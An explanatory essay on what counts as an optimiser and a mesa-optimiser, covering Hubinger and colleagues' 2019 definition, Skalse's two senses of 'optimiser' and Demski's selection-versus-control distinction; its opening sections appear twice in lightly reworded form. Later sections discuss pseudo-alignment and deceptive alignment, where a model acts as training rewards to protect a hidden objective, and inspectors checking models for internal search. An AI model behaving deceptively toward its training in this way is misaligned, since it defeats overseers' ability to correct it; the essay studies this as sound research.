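# Two senses of "optimiser": solving a problem and steering an environment, and what the difference means for mesa-optimisers

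## What is an optimiser, and what is a mesa-optimiser?

An optimiser, in the loosest sense, is anything that makes some quantity as large or as small as it can. Researchers in artificial intelligence apply the word to route-planning software, to the procedure that trains a neural network, and sometimes to a person or an animal pursuing a goal. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that does some optimising of its own when it runs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Joar Skalse, one of the paper's five authors, argued soon afterwards that "optimiser" had two senses, solving a stated problem and pushing one's surroundings towards some outcome. Much of what people believe about mesa-optimisers depends on which sense they have in mind.

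### Training as a search

Programmers choose a neural network's architecture, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A program then finds parameter values that work, so programmers don't write the network's behaviour line by line. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the standard example of a model that tells cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the model has to turn them into a single answer, 0 for dog or 1 for cat. A cost function, or loss, measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of labelled pictures. Training changes the parameters until the loss is small.

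The usual method is gradient descent. At each step, the program calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is a search in a fairly plain sense, because the candidates are all the possible parameter settings, the loss ranks them, and the procedure moves from worse settings to better ones. Machine-learning engineers usually use "the optimizer" to mean this update rule or some refinement of it.

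Hanada keeps some of the labelled pictures out of training and uses them as a test, because a model could memorise its training pictures and still fail on new ones. The held-back pictures normally come from the training distribution, which is the range of situations from which the training examples are drawn. The test therefore shows how well the model does on new pictures of a familiar kind, but very little about how it would do on kinds of picture that nobody collected.

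### The reinforcement learning loop

Many tasks have no labelled right answers. In chess, for example, nobody can label every position with the correct move, but it is easy to see who won. Reinforcement learning handles such tasks with a loop, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes. An agent receives an observation from an environment and chooses an action. The action goes back to the environment, which returns a numerical reward and the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. In chess, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win at the end of the game and 0 otherwise. The agent receives this reward but is never shown which move would have been best.

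Training then looks for a policy with a high total. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity as

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where s₀ is the state at the start, a₀ the action taken there, R the reward for taking an action in a state, T the last step, and E the average over everything that chance might bring along the way. In this notation the best policy is the one with the highest V.

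Textbooks disagree on where the reward comes from. In *Dive into Deep Learning* the environment supplies it, while in Murphy's diagram the agent computes it internally by comparing its own state with a goal. The mathematics is the same either way, but the difference suggests that whoever sets up the problem has some choice about where to draw the line between agent and environment.

They do tend to agree in describing reward as what the agent is after. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), for instance, calls maximum cumulative reward the agent's "ultimate goal". This is convenient, but it blurs the distinction between the standard used to select a policy and a goal within the policy. The training procedure selects policies for high reward, but the policy it ends up with may not contain anything like a goal. It could be a lookup table with one stored action for each observation, which,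 as Hubinger and colleagues note, will never be a mesa-optimiser.

### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of candidates for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The candidates can be outputs, plans, policies, strategies or something similar.

Gradient descent meets the definition, with parameter settings as its candidates. So does a planning algorithm that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. An image classifier generally does not, because although training drove its error down, the classifier itself does no searching when it labels a picture. But a neural network can be an optimiser in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a game-playing network that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves as part of its computation.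 Its designers built in the tree search, but the worry is that training might produce something similar that nobody designed.

The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it runs no search and contains no objective. The optimiser was the person who arrived at the cap by searching through possible objects for one that would hold the water in.

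Daniel Filan published the example before the paper, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), and credited it to Abram Demski. He used it to challenge a definition that says a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the system were missing or did something random instead. The cap meets this definition. Filan's liver also meets it with respect to his bank balance, because he would earn nothing without a working liver, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would leave him richer. Yet nobody would call the liver an optimiser of bank balances. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that the definition also excludes some real optimisers. If a backup would bring about the same result whenever an optimiser dropped out, removing the optimiser wouldn't change the result,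 so the definition wouldn't count it as an optimiser.

This shows that one simple definition by results is wrong, but not that a definition has to look inside the system. Evan Hubinger gave a more direct argument for looking inside in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose training could produce either of two models, one that searches for actions under an objective of its own and one that only follows rules of thumb. They might behave identically on every training example but quite differently in new situations. We can't distinguish them by their training behaviour, so to predict which one training will produce, we have to ask what kinds of internal machinery the training procedure favours. That requires a description of an optimiser in terms of its machinery.

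Filan was not entirely persuaded, because gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and researchers know little about the insides of neural networks. He suggested that it might therefore be easier to predict how a trained model will behave than what it will contain. Hubinger accepted both observations, but replied that when several models behave equally well in training, something other than their behaviour must determine which one is selected.

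I think the reply is right as far as it goes.

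## What is an optimiser, and what is a mesa-optimiser?

An optimiser, in the loosest sense, is anything that makes some quantity as large or as small as it can. AI researchers apply the word to route-planning software, to the procedure that trains a neural network, and sometimes to a person or animal pursuing a goal. A mesa-optimiser is a model that has been shaped by a training procedure and that does some optimising of its own when it runs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Joar Skalse, a co-author, argued soon afterwards that "optimiser" had two senses: solving a stated problem, and pushing one's surroundings towards some outcome. Much of what people believe about mesa-optimisers depends on which sense they have in mind.

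### Training as a search

Programmers fix a neural network's architecture, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. They then use a program to find parameter values that work, instead of writing the network's behaviour line by line. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the standard example of a model that tells cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the model has to turn them into a single answer, 0 for dog or 1 for cat. A cost function, or loss, measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of labelled pictures. Training changes the parameters until the loss is small.

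The usual method is gradient descent. At each step the program calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. This is a search in a fairly plain sense, since the candidates are all the possible parameter settings, the loss ranks them, and the procedure moves from worse settings to better ones. When machine-learning engineers talk about "the optimiser", they usually mean this update rule or some refinement of it.

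Hanada keeps some of the labelled pictures out of training and uses them as a test, because a model could memorise its training pictures and still fail on new ones. These held-back pictures normally come from the training distribution, which is the range of situations from which the training examples come. The test therefore shows how the model does on new pictures of a familiar kind, but very little about how it would do on kinds of picture that nobody collected.

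### The reinforcement learning loop

Many tasks come without labelled right answers. In chess, for example, nobody can label every position with the correct move, but anyone can see who won. Reinforcement learning handles such tasks with a loop, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes. An agent receives an observation from an environment and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The action goes back to the environment, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number, and the next observation. In chess, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win at the end of the game and 0 otherwise. The agent is told how much reward it got, but not which move would have been best.

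Training then looks for a policy with a high total. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity as

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where s₀ is the state at the start, a₀ the agent's action there, R the reward for an action in a state, T the last step, and E the average over everything that chance might bring along the way. The best policy is the one with the highest V.

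Textbooks disagree about where the reward comes from. In *Dive into Deep Learning* the environment supplies it, while in Murphy's diagram the agent computes it internally by comparing its own state with a goal. The total to maximise is the same either way, but the difference suggests that whoever sets up the problem has some freedom in where to draw the line between agent and environment.

Training selects policies for high reward, but the selected policy may not contain anything like a goal. It might be a lookup table, with one stored action for each observation, and Hubinger and colleagues note that such a table will never be a mesa-optimiser. Describing reward as the agent's goal is common and convenient, but it blurs the difference between the standard used to select a policy and a goal within the policy. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), for instance, calls maximum cumulative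 reward the agent's "ultimate goal".

### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of candidates for ones that score high on some objective function, and if it contains an explicit representation of that function. The candidates can be outputs, plans, policies, strategies or something similar.

Gradient descent meets the definition, with parameter settings as its candidates. So does a planning algorithm that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. An image classifier generally does not, because although training reduced its error, it doesn't search when it labels a picture. Some neural networks are optimisers, though. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent that looks ahead through a tree of possible futures as part of its computation. Its designers built in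 the tree search. The worry is that training might produce something similar without anyone designing it.

The definition is distinctive because it concerns internal structure rather than input-output behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search and contains no objective, so it is not an optimiser. The optimiser was the person who searched through possible objects for one that would hold the water in, and the cap is the result of that search.

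The bottle cap example predates the paper. It appeared in Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), which credits it to the researcher Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against a tempting definition, on which a system optimises some quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the system were missing or did something random instead. The cap passes that test, and so does Filan's liver with respect to his bank balance. Without a working liver he would earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would leave him richer. Yet it seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of bank balances. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that the test also wrongly excludes some optimisers. If a backup would bring about the same result whenever an optimiser dropped out, removing the optimiser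 would change nothing, so it would fail the test.

This rules out one simple definition based on results, but it doesn't prove that a definition has to refer to a system's internals. Evan Hubinger gave a more direct argument for that in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose training could produce either a model that searches for actions under an objective of its own or a model that has only a collection of rules of thumb. The two might behave identically on every training example but quite differently in new situations. Since we can't distinguish them by their behaviour in training, to predict which one we'll get we have to ask what kinds of internal mechanism the training procedure favours. To do that, we need to describe an optimiser in terms of its mechanism.

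Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers know little about the insides of neural networks, so it might be easier to predict how a trained model will behave than what it will contain. Hubinger accepted both observations but replied that when several models behave equally well in training, something other than behaviour must determine which one is selected.

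That seems right, but a definition by structure is only useful if we can check the structure. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser. This, along with how little anyone could learn from a network's internals, would make it hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser. When Filan later looked back on his own post, he knew of no definition that both avoided his counterexamples and let people check whether a system's mechanism met it.

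### Base optimisers, mesa-optimisers and their objectives

When training produces an optimiser, there are two optimisers involved. The base optimiser is the training procedure, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the criterion by which it selects models, such as a loss or the expected total reward. The mesa-optimiser is the trained model, and the mesa-objective is the criterion that this model uses in its own search. Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". In meta-optimisation, somebody places an optimiser above the training procedure to tune it, whereas a mesa-optimiser sits one level below the training procedure. The mesa-optimiser is the network itself running a particular type of algorithm, not a small agent inside the network.

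The behavioural objective is the objective that a system appears to pursue, judged only by what it does. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, would recover. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, but it is a useless one that scores 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else.

Suppose a company trains a network to plan routes for its delivery vans and rewards it when parcels arrive on time. Punctuality is the base objective. The network might learn to search for the shortest route, and minimising distance would then be its mesa-objective. An observer who infers an objective from the routes alone is estimating the behavioural objective. As long as short routes are also punctual, the three objectives are hard to tell apart.

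Nobody at the company wrote the mesa-objective. Training produced it because it gave good results on the training distribution, and after training the base objective has no influence on the network's output. The network will still pick the short road on a day when it is jammed. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it in some other situations.

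Some later writers include the mismatch in their definition of mesa-optimisation. *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, defines it as learned models becoming internal optimisers whose objectives diverge from the training goals. The 2019 definition requires no divergence, so a network that searched for punctual routes, as the company intended, would also be a mesa-optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with evolution, which selects organisms for genetic fitness but produced human brains that plan towards their own goals, which for some people include not having children. They offer this as "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

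### Optimisation power in bits

The 2019 definition sorts systems into optimisers and everything else, without saying how much optimising any of them does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already proposed a measure of the amount in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and he started from the other end, with the outcome. List the possible outcomes, rank them by preference, and find the share that is at least as good as the outcome reached, counting that outcome itself. Then

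optimisation power in bits = log₂(1 / share).

The best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores 10 bits, because the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024, and 1,024 is 2^10. In the example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. The worst outcome always scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good. Each additional bit halves the share, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

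The formula needs a baseline and a preference ordering, but supplies neither. An informal explanation of the measure refers to the number of random tries it would take to do as well, and *How to measure optimisation power* raises the obvious objection that nobody has specified what a random try is. The preference ordering is a problem because someone could choose it after seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so someone who ranks the observed sequence above all others can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation.

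Yudkowsky saw the problem with the coin. He answered that we should call a system an optimiser only if saying what it prefers and how powerful it is shortens our description of what happens, and if no better description avoids the idea of optimisation. The bottle cap fails this condition, as Filan acknowledged, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description. Filan was still uncomfortable with the condition, because a program might be easy to predict from its source code and still be an optimiser.

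Hubinger and colleagues also measure optimisation in bits, counting how many times an optimiser can halve its search space. Their space contains candidate policies, while Yudkowsky's contains outcomes. Ten bits could therefore describe a program that picked the best of 1,024 candidates and printed its name, or a system that brought about the best of 1,024 states of the world.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal search, but the danger they have in mind is a system whose behaviour coherently pushes the world towards an unsafe objective. In a footnote, they connect the two by assuming that a system that searches has enough structure for one to expect coherent objectives from it. They think this assumption is reasonable, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such behaviour. The meaning of "optimiser" therefore matters to an inspector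 who checks models for internal search. If search is not necessary, the inspector could pass a model that steers the world somewhere terrible without searching. If search is not sufficient, the inspector could raise the alarm over a model that searches constantly but doesn't steer the world towards anything.

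## What are the two senses, and can a system have one without the other?

Hubinger and colleagues left it unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour that worries them. In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse in effect argues that it is neither. He describes one system that solves problems without steering its environment and another that does the reverse. He was directly criticising a passage on tool AI in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he thought moved from solving to steering without explanation. He doesn't claim to have discovered the distinction. He writes that the mesa-optimisation paper's co-authors were aware of it while they worked on the paper, and that he isn't sure who pointed it out first.

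### The two definitions

In the first sense, which Skalse labels "optimizer_1", an optimiser is a system that solves a computational optimisation problem. His examples are gradient descent, linear program solvers and SAT solvers. A linear program solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints, and a SAT solver looks for true and false values that make a logical formula true.

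In the second sense, which he labels "optimizer_2", an optimiser is a system that optimises its environment. People are optimisers in this sense because they "robustly take actions that push our environment in a certain direction". Reinforcement learning agents are too, but only within the environment they run in.

This report uses "narrow optimiser" for the first kind and "environment-steering system" for the second, because numbered labels are easy to mix up. "Narrow" refers to the system's task, not to how well the system does it. Skalse proposed "consequentialist" or "goal-directed" for the second kind and saw no need for a special word for the first. His names suggest more than his definition requires. In ordinary usage, a consequentialist weighs consequences, but a system meets the definition if its outputs systematically push its surroundings in one direction, by whatever means.

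The boundary of the first definition is also unclear. One commenter on the post understood why gradient descent was an optimiser, since it reduces a cost, but not why a SAT solver was. A formula is either satisfied or it isn't, so there seems to be nothing to maximise. Skalse replied that many SAT solvers work by optimising something. For instance, they might search for values that satisfy as many of the formula's clauses as possible, or reduce the size of the clauses. Another commenter added that a solver that tried random values for all the variables until it found a solution would perhaps not be an optimiser. Both kinds of solver would solve the same problem and could return the same answer, so on this view whether a program is a narrow optimiser depends on its algorithm.

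### A linear program wired to a robot

To show that solving doesn't imply steering, Skalse imagines somebody connecting a linear program solver to a reinforcement learning environment. He gives no numbers, but a small problem will do. Suppose the solver has to

maximise 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The permitted points form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). A linear formula always reaches its maximum over such a region at one of the corners, so the simplex method, a classic algorithm for these problems, moves from corner to corner as long as the value rises. It starts at (0, 0), where the value is 0, and increases x first because x has the larger coefficient. The limit x ≤ 3 stops it at (3, 0), where the value is 9. It then increases y until the limit x + y ≤ 4 stops it at (3, 1), where the value is 11. No neighbouring corner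 is better, so it returns (3, 1). This is the maximum because 3x + 2y equals 2(x + y) + x, which the constraints limit to at most 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

This program is a narrow optimiser. It also meets the 2019 definition, because it searches through candidates and explicitly represents its objective in the coefficients 3 and 2.

Suppose the solver is connected to a robot with two wheels, so that x sets the speed of the left wheel and y the right. The left wheel turns three times as fast as the right, and the robot drives in a tight clockwise circle. It circles by the door if it starts there, and if somebody carries it across the room, it continues circling in the new spot. The solver gets no information about where the robot is, and the 11 it reached doesn't measure anything in the room. It sends the same command whatever state the robot is in, so chance or other people determine where the robot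 ends up.

A constant command isn't always this useless. If someone had wired the robot so that the output (3, 1) meant "straight ahead", the robot would reliably end up against a wall. Skalse allows for such cases, since he says only that there is no reason to expect steering unless somebody does the "hooking up" in a particularly creative way. But here whoever wired the robot would have chosen the outcome, and a switch stuck on could replace the solver.

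A cleverer arrangement gives the solver a new problem at every step. Suppose the robot moves along a line, a sensor reports its position p, and the solver picks the move u between −3 and 3 that minimises the distance |p + u − 10|. (This can be rewritten as a linear program in a line or two.) From position 4, the robot moves 3, then 3 again, and stays at 10. From position 15, it moves back 3 and then 2. If somebody pushes it away from 10, it returns. Engineers build real controllers on this principle and call it model predictive control.

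The robot and its solver now steer, although the solver's code hasn't changed. The problem now describes how a move changes the robot's position and sets 10 as the target, the sensor keeps the problem up to date, and the motors carry out the answer. So a narrow optimiser can be a working part of a system that steers its environment, but you have to add the steering. Some commenters disputed even this, arguing that a computer has no sharp boundary, so every solver acts on some surroundings.

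### A learner in a corridor

Skalse's example of steering without solving is "a simple tabular RL agent", a reinforcement learning agent that keeps its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. Again he gives no numbers, so this example uses a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, but moving left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and no other move earns a reward. The discount is 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

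Q-learning is a standard way to fill in the table. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every cell s and action a, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in cell s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each move, it makes the replacement

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new cell, and max Q(s′, ·) is the larger of the two entries for that cell, or zero if the episode is over. The step size α controls how far each experience shifts the estimate. Since nothing in this corridor happens by chance, α can be 1, and the rule then simply writes r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, ·) into the table.

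Suppose every entry starts at zero and the agent happens to walk right all the way from cell 1. On the first walk only the last move changes anything, and Q(3, right) becomes 1. On the second walk, the move out of cell 2 leads to a cell whose best entry is 1, so Q(2, right) becomes 0.9. On the third, Q(1, right) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. News of the reward travels back one cell per walk. Once the agent has also tried every move to the left often enough, the table stops changing:

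| Cell | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

If we switch off learning and have the agent always take the action with the larger entry, it moves right in every cell. It reaches the goal in three moves from cell 1, two from cell 2 and one from cell 3. This is steering, though only in a very small world, because the agent heads for the goal from every cell, even after somebody moves it back.

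A switch stuck on "right" would do as well in this corridor. But if we move the reward to cell 2 and retrain the agent, it learns to go right from cell 1 and left from cells 3 and 4, which no constant command could do.

Skalse's claim that the agent runs no optimisation algorithm is hard to defend while the agent is still learning. The replacement rule is a procedure for finding the values of the best possible behaviour, and it corrects the table until no errors remain. Skalse lists gradient descent as a narrow optimiser, and it is hard to see why Q-learning isn't one too. He also describes an agent that "would eventually come to" push its environment in some direction, which sounds like an agent that still includes its learning rule. That agent would be an optimiser in both senses. The example works only if we treat the learning rule as the base optimiser and only the finished table as the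 agent.

Even with learning switched off, the agent compares two entries before each move and takes the larger. Formally, this is a selection between two scored candidates. The scores are a poor objective, because they are left over from training and the agent doesn't predict where a move will lead, but the process could still be called a tiny search.

We can remove the comparison altogether by replacing the numbers in the table with the move "right" for every cell before the agent runs. The new agent looks up its cell and makes the move listed there, so it moves exactly as the old one did. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this kind of lookup table can never be a mesa-optimiser, but it still takes the agent to cell 4 from anywhere in the corridor.

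I think the example still works in this simplified form, as long as "optimiser" in the first sense means a system that runs an optimisation algorithm. Skalse treats this as equivalent to solving an optimisation problem, but the two differ here. The three-line table contains the solution to a problem, how to collect the reward soonest, but that solution was found earlier, during training.

The example also proves only that steering without search is possible. Its table needs just three instructions for four cells, but nobody could write out a table for every situation a person might meet.

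### Four kinds of system

If neither property implies the other, there should be systems of all four kinds, and there are:

| Kind of system | Runs an optimisation algorithm? | Steers its surroundings? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | A chess program that searches through possible moves and plays the best one it finds |
| Narrow optimiser only | Yes | No | The solver that returns (3, 1), whether or not anybody connects it to a robot's wheels |
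| Environment-steering system only | No | Yes | The corridor agent with learning switched off and one stored move per cell |
| Neither | No | No | A trained image classifier that prints "cat" or "dog" |

The chess program is the least controversial entry. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a post from the same 2019 work on learned optimisation, describes the best Go, chess and shogi programs of the time as combining a hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search with learned rules of thumb. This search tries many possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. The program's candidates are its own next moves, and by playing them it pushes game after game towards a win against opponents who are trying to stop it. It steers nothing beyond the chessboard, which is its whole environment.

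But if the same program runs overnight analysing old games and nobody reads the results, it belongs in the second row, though it searches just as much as before. The classifier can change rows too. If it is connected to a cat flap that opens only for cats, it modestly steers its environment by keeping the neighbour's dog out of the kitchen day after day.

This suggests that running an optimisation algorithm is a property of the program alone, while steering also depends on the program's sensors, its motors and the readers of its output. Someone who fully understood the code could tell whether it runs an optimisation algorithm, but they would also need to know what the program was connected to before they could tell whether it steers.

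### Knowledge, caring and agents

Several people replied to Skalse with their own accounts of the distinction. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter on AI alignment, agreed that the distinction was important and suggested that it depends on whether the optimiser has knowledge about the environment. The standard examples of narrow optimisers have none, but he thought that even a SAT solver would look like the second kind if somebody encoded the dynamics of the world for it.

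This fits the two robots. The problem "maximise 3x + 2y" contains no information about the room, while the problem with |p + u − 10| includes a small model of how the robot moves. But that knowledge isn't enough for steering unless something acts on it. If the second robot's motors were disconnected, its solver would contain the same model but would no longer steer anything.

Knowledge of the environment may not be necessary either. The stripped-down corridor agent has three stored instructions and no description of the corridor. One commenter similarly replied to Shah that an algorithm might have "stumbled upon an effective strategy" without having a good model of its environment. Shah could reply that the strategy is a form of knowledge, since a table of "right, right, right" contains information about where the reward is. That seems fair, but if any effective strategy counts as knowledge,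 then saying that the agent has knowledge of its environment adds little to saying that it acts effectively there, which is what we were trying to explain.

Another commenter suggested the difference might be whether the optimiser cares about the environment. The commenter thought knowing and caring might be equivalent in some sense, and wasn't satisfied with either account.

On a plain reading, a system cares about its environment if its objective concerns the state the environment ends up in. This test settles some cases that a test of knowledge doesn't. A program that searches an accurate street map for the longest street name is an optimiser with plenty of knowledge about the town, but its objective doesn't favour one state of the town over another. The robot's solver, by contrast, has an objective that ranks the robot's positions.

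The difficulties are similar, though. The disconnected solver still ranks positions but moves nothing. The corridor agent contains no objective once the numbers are gone, so it could care about cell 4 only in the sense that it reliably goes there. Both suggestions seem to me better as descriptions of how a capable steering system is likely to work than as definitions of steering.

A third proposal, from a commenter, keeps "optimiser" for systems of the first kind and defines an "agent" as an optimiser that searches over its own possible actions. This is a mechanistic definition, the kind Hubinger defended on AXRP. The commenter thought Skalse's behavioural definition was useful too, but preferred this one because they considered mechanistic definitions generally more useful.

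The chess program is an agent in this sense when it plays, and so is the robot that recalculates its move at every step. The street-name program isn't, because it searches through names. The stripped-down corridor agent isn't one either, despite its name, because it doesn't search.

Another commenter asked whether this made "agent" just a special case of the first sense. It does, because the definition starts from an optimiser and adds a condition. That makes it a strange replacement for the second sense, since it excludes everything that steers without searching. It may also include some things that don't steer. The robot driving in circles has a solver that searches over pairs of wheel speeds. Those speeds are the robot's actions, but the solver's objective has nothing to do with where the wheels take the robot. The definition could exclude this case by requiring the search to compare the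 effects of actions, but as given it doesn't.

The narrower term does describe one important way to steer an environment, in a form that somebody could look for inside a system. Abram Demski thought that Skalse was drawing the same distinction that his own *Selection vs Control* draws between comparing many candidates and acting well along the one path taken.

The risks that people attribute to mesa-optimisers depend on which sense is meant. The commenter who proposed "agent" argued that pseudo-alignment needs only a narrow optimiser, since every search procedure has an objective and training may have produced the wrong one. By this argument, the delivery company's route planner could be pseudo-aligned even if it only printed routes.

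Deceptive alignment, in which a model does what training rewards in order to protect a different objective of its own, is more demanding. The same commenter thought it probably requires an optimiser in the second sense. This is plausible, because such a model has to choose its outputs for their effect on something outside the immediate task, namely the training process that could change it. A planner that only ranks routes by length doesn't choose its outputs this way. So evidence that a network contains a search would be directly relevant to pseudo-alignment, but we'd need to know much more about what the search was over before worrying about deception.

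Skalse made a similar point when a commenter cited evolution in defence of Bostrom. He said that evolution selects organisms for how well they optimise their environment, not for how well they solve computational problems, so it isn't clear when one can generalise from it. An animal that excelled at linear programming but didn't look for food would leave no descendants. Human brains may therefore show that selecting for steering can produce steering, but they are weaker evidence about a network trained only to return correct answers.

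## Does a mesa-optimiser have to search?

Under the 2019 definition, a mesa-optimiser has to search, because only systems that search internally count as optimisers. Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in reply. He thought people were using "optimiser" for two clusters of things, and that the mesa-optimisation paper's choice to keep one and rule out the other "isn't obviously right". Some of the systems it ruled out are very good at reaching a target, and a model that reaches a bad target isn't safe just because it doesn't search.

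### Selection and control

Demski's standard case of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm for problems with too many candidates to check one by one. Suppose a program has to find a short route through twenty addresses. It starts with any order of visits, swaps two of them at random and measures the new route. If the new route is shorter, the program keeps it. If the new route is longer by a distance d, the program still keeps it with probability

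e^(−d/T),

where T, the "temperature", falls as the run goes on. At T = 4 km the program accepts a route that is 2 km longer about 61% of the time, and at T = 0.5 km less than 2% of the time. It therefore wanders widely at first, which helps it to get away from mediocre routes, and later accepts almost nothing but improvements. After a million swaps it prints one route.

The program can produce any order of visits and gets a score for each one it tries. The routes it has already tried don't change the length of any route. Vans drive only the route it prints, so trying a bad route just takes some computing time.

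His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. A sensor repeatedly detects the direction of a hot engine, and the fins turn the missile towards it. The missile has only one flight, so it can't try bearing left, see the result, and then go back and bear right. Each adjustment affects the outcome and limits later adjustments, and full information about the outcome arrives too late to use.

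This matters for measuring optimisation in bits. The annealing program defines both its candidates and its score, so we can compare the route it printed with a random one. The missile makes only one flight, so somebody has to decide whether to compare it with a flight where the fins were locked, a flight where they moved at random, or no launch at all. Each comparison could give a different number of bits. The missile may also contain no score, in which case an observer has to infer what it is aiming at.

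Demski tried several ways to reduce the contrast to a single feature, and none of them quite worked. Selection usually has better feedback, but gradient descent, a form of selection, often works from imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. In selection, earlier choices usually don't affect how good later ones are, but the same is true for a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, which Demski counts as control because each pull wins or loses real money. He preferred the idea that selection cares only about the end result, while control cares about every outcome on the way. But natural selection, which he was sure is selection, has no end result, and every organism in it really lives or dies. Some readers decided that evolution was a controller by his own criteria. He finished by suggesting that "selection" and "control" might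 describe ways of analysing a system more than types of system.

### From bottle cap to chess program

To show what the 2019 definition leaves out, Demski lined up five things in rough order of how much they resemble an agent.

A bottle cap has no real sensors and no moving parts to act with, and it does one job predictably. A thermostat has a sensor, a heater and a rule that corrects the temperature when it drifts. Ordinary thermostats store the target temperature, but Demski imagines more complicated ones in which many sensors and switches work together and no single part holds the target. He describes plants as very complex thermostats of this type, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without an explicit target.

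A guided missile may also have a simple model of the world that tracks its target. Demski supposes that it then uses a formula to calculate how to steer, though he isn't sure about real missiles. A chess program goes further and examines a great many possible moves before choosing each one. Playing a game is still a control problem, because every move counts and there are no second attempts.

Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition. Demski thought that things start to look like agents somewhere before that point. The missile is the most awkward case for the definition. It has a model of the world and an objective within that model, and it calculates how to reach the objective. Yet under the definition it has no mesa-objective, because it uses a formula instead of a search.

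One of the paper's co-authors explained the choice in a reply to Demski. Given a very different input, a selecting system will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, and the missile is a reason for doubt, since a steering formula can work for a target in any direction, including untested ones. The co-author added that a purely behavioural definition would be better to have, because behaviour is what causes the damage, but the team hadn't managed to find one.

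### Searches inside controllers, and the reverse

The chess program is a controller with a search inside it, a design Demski calls the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. We can judge such a system by how well its search does according to its own model, and by how well the whole system does in the world. In chess these two measures stay close because the program's model of the rules is exact. A route planner with an old street map might run a faultless search and still send a van to a bridge that closed last year. Mixing up selection and control annoyed Demski partly because it looked to him like mistaking the map for the territory.

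A search can also design a controller. Engineers often train a robot's neural network in a physics simulation, where gradient descent can use a huge number of trials, and then put the trained network into a real robot that can't retry its actions. Evolution does something similar with living things, without the simulation. Mesa-optimisers also arise this way. The base optimiser selects a system that, in reinforcement learning, has to control its environment. This doesn't settle whether the system itself contains a search.

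The nesting can go deeper. When each test uses a lot of resources, a search has to choose its next candidate carefully, and that choice is itself a control problem because tests can't be undone. Some algorithms pick the next test by modelling how good the untested candidates are likely to be.

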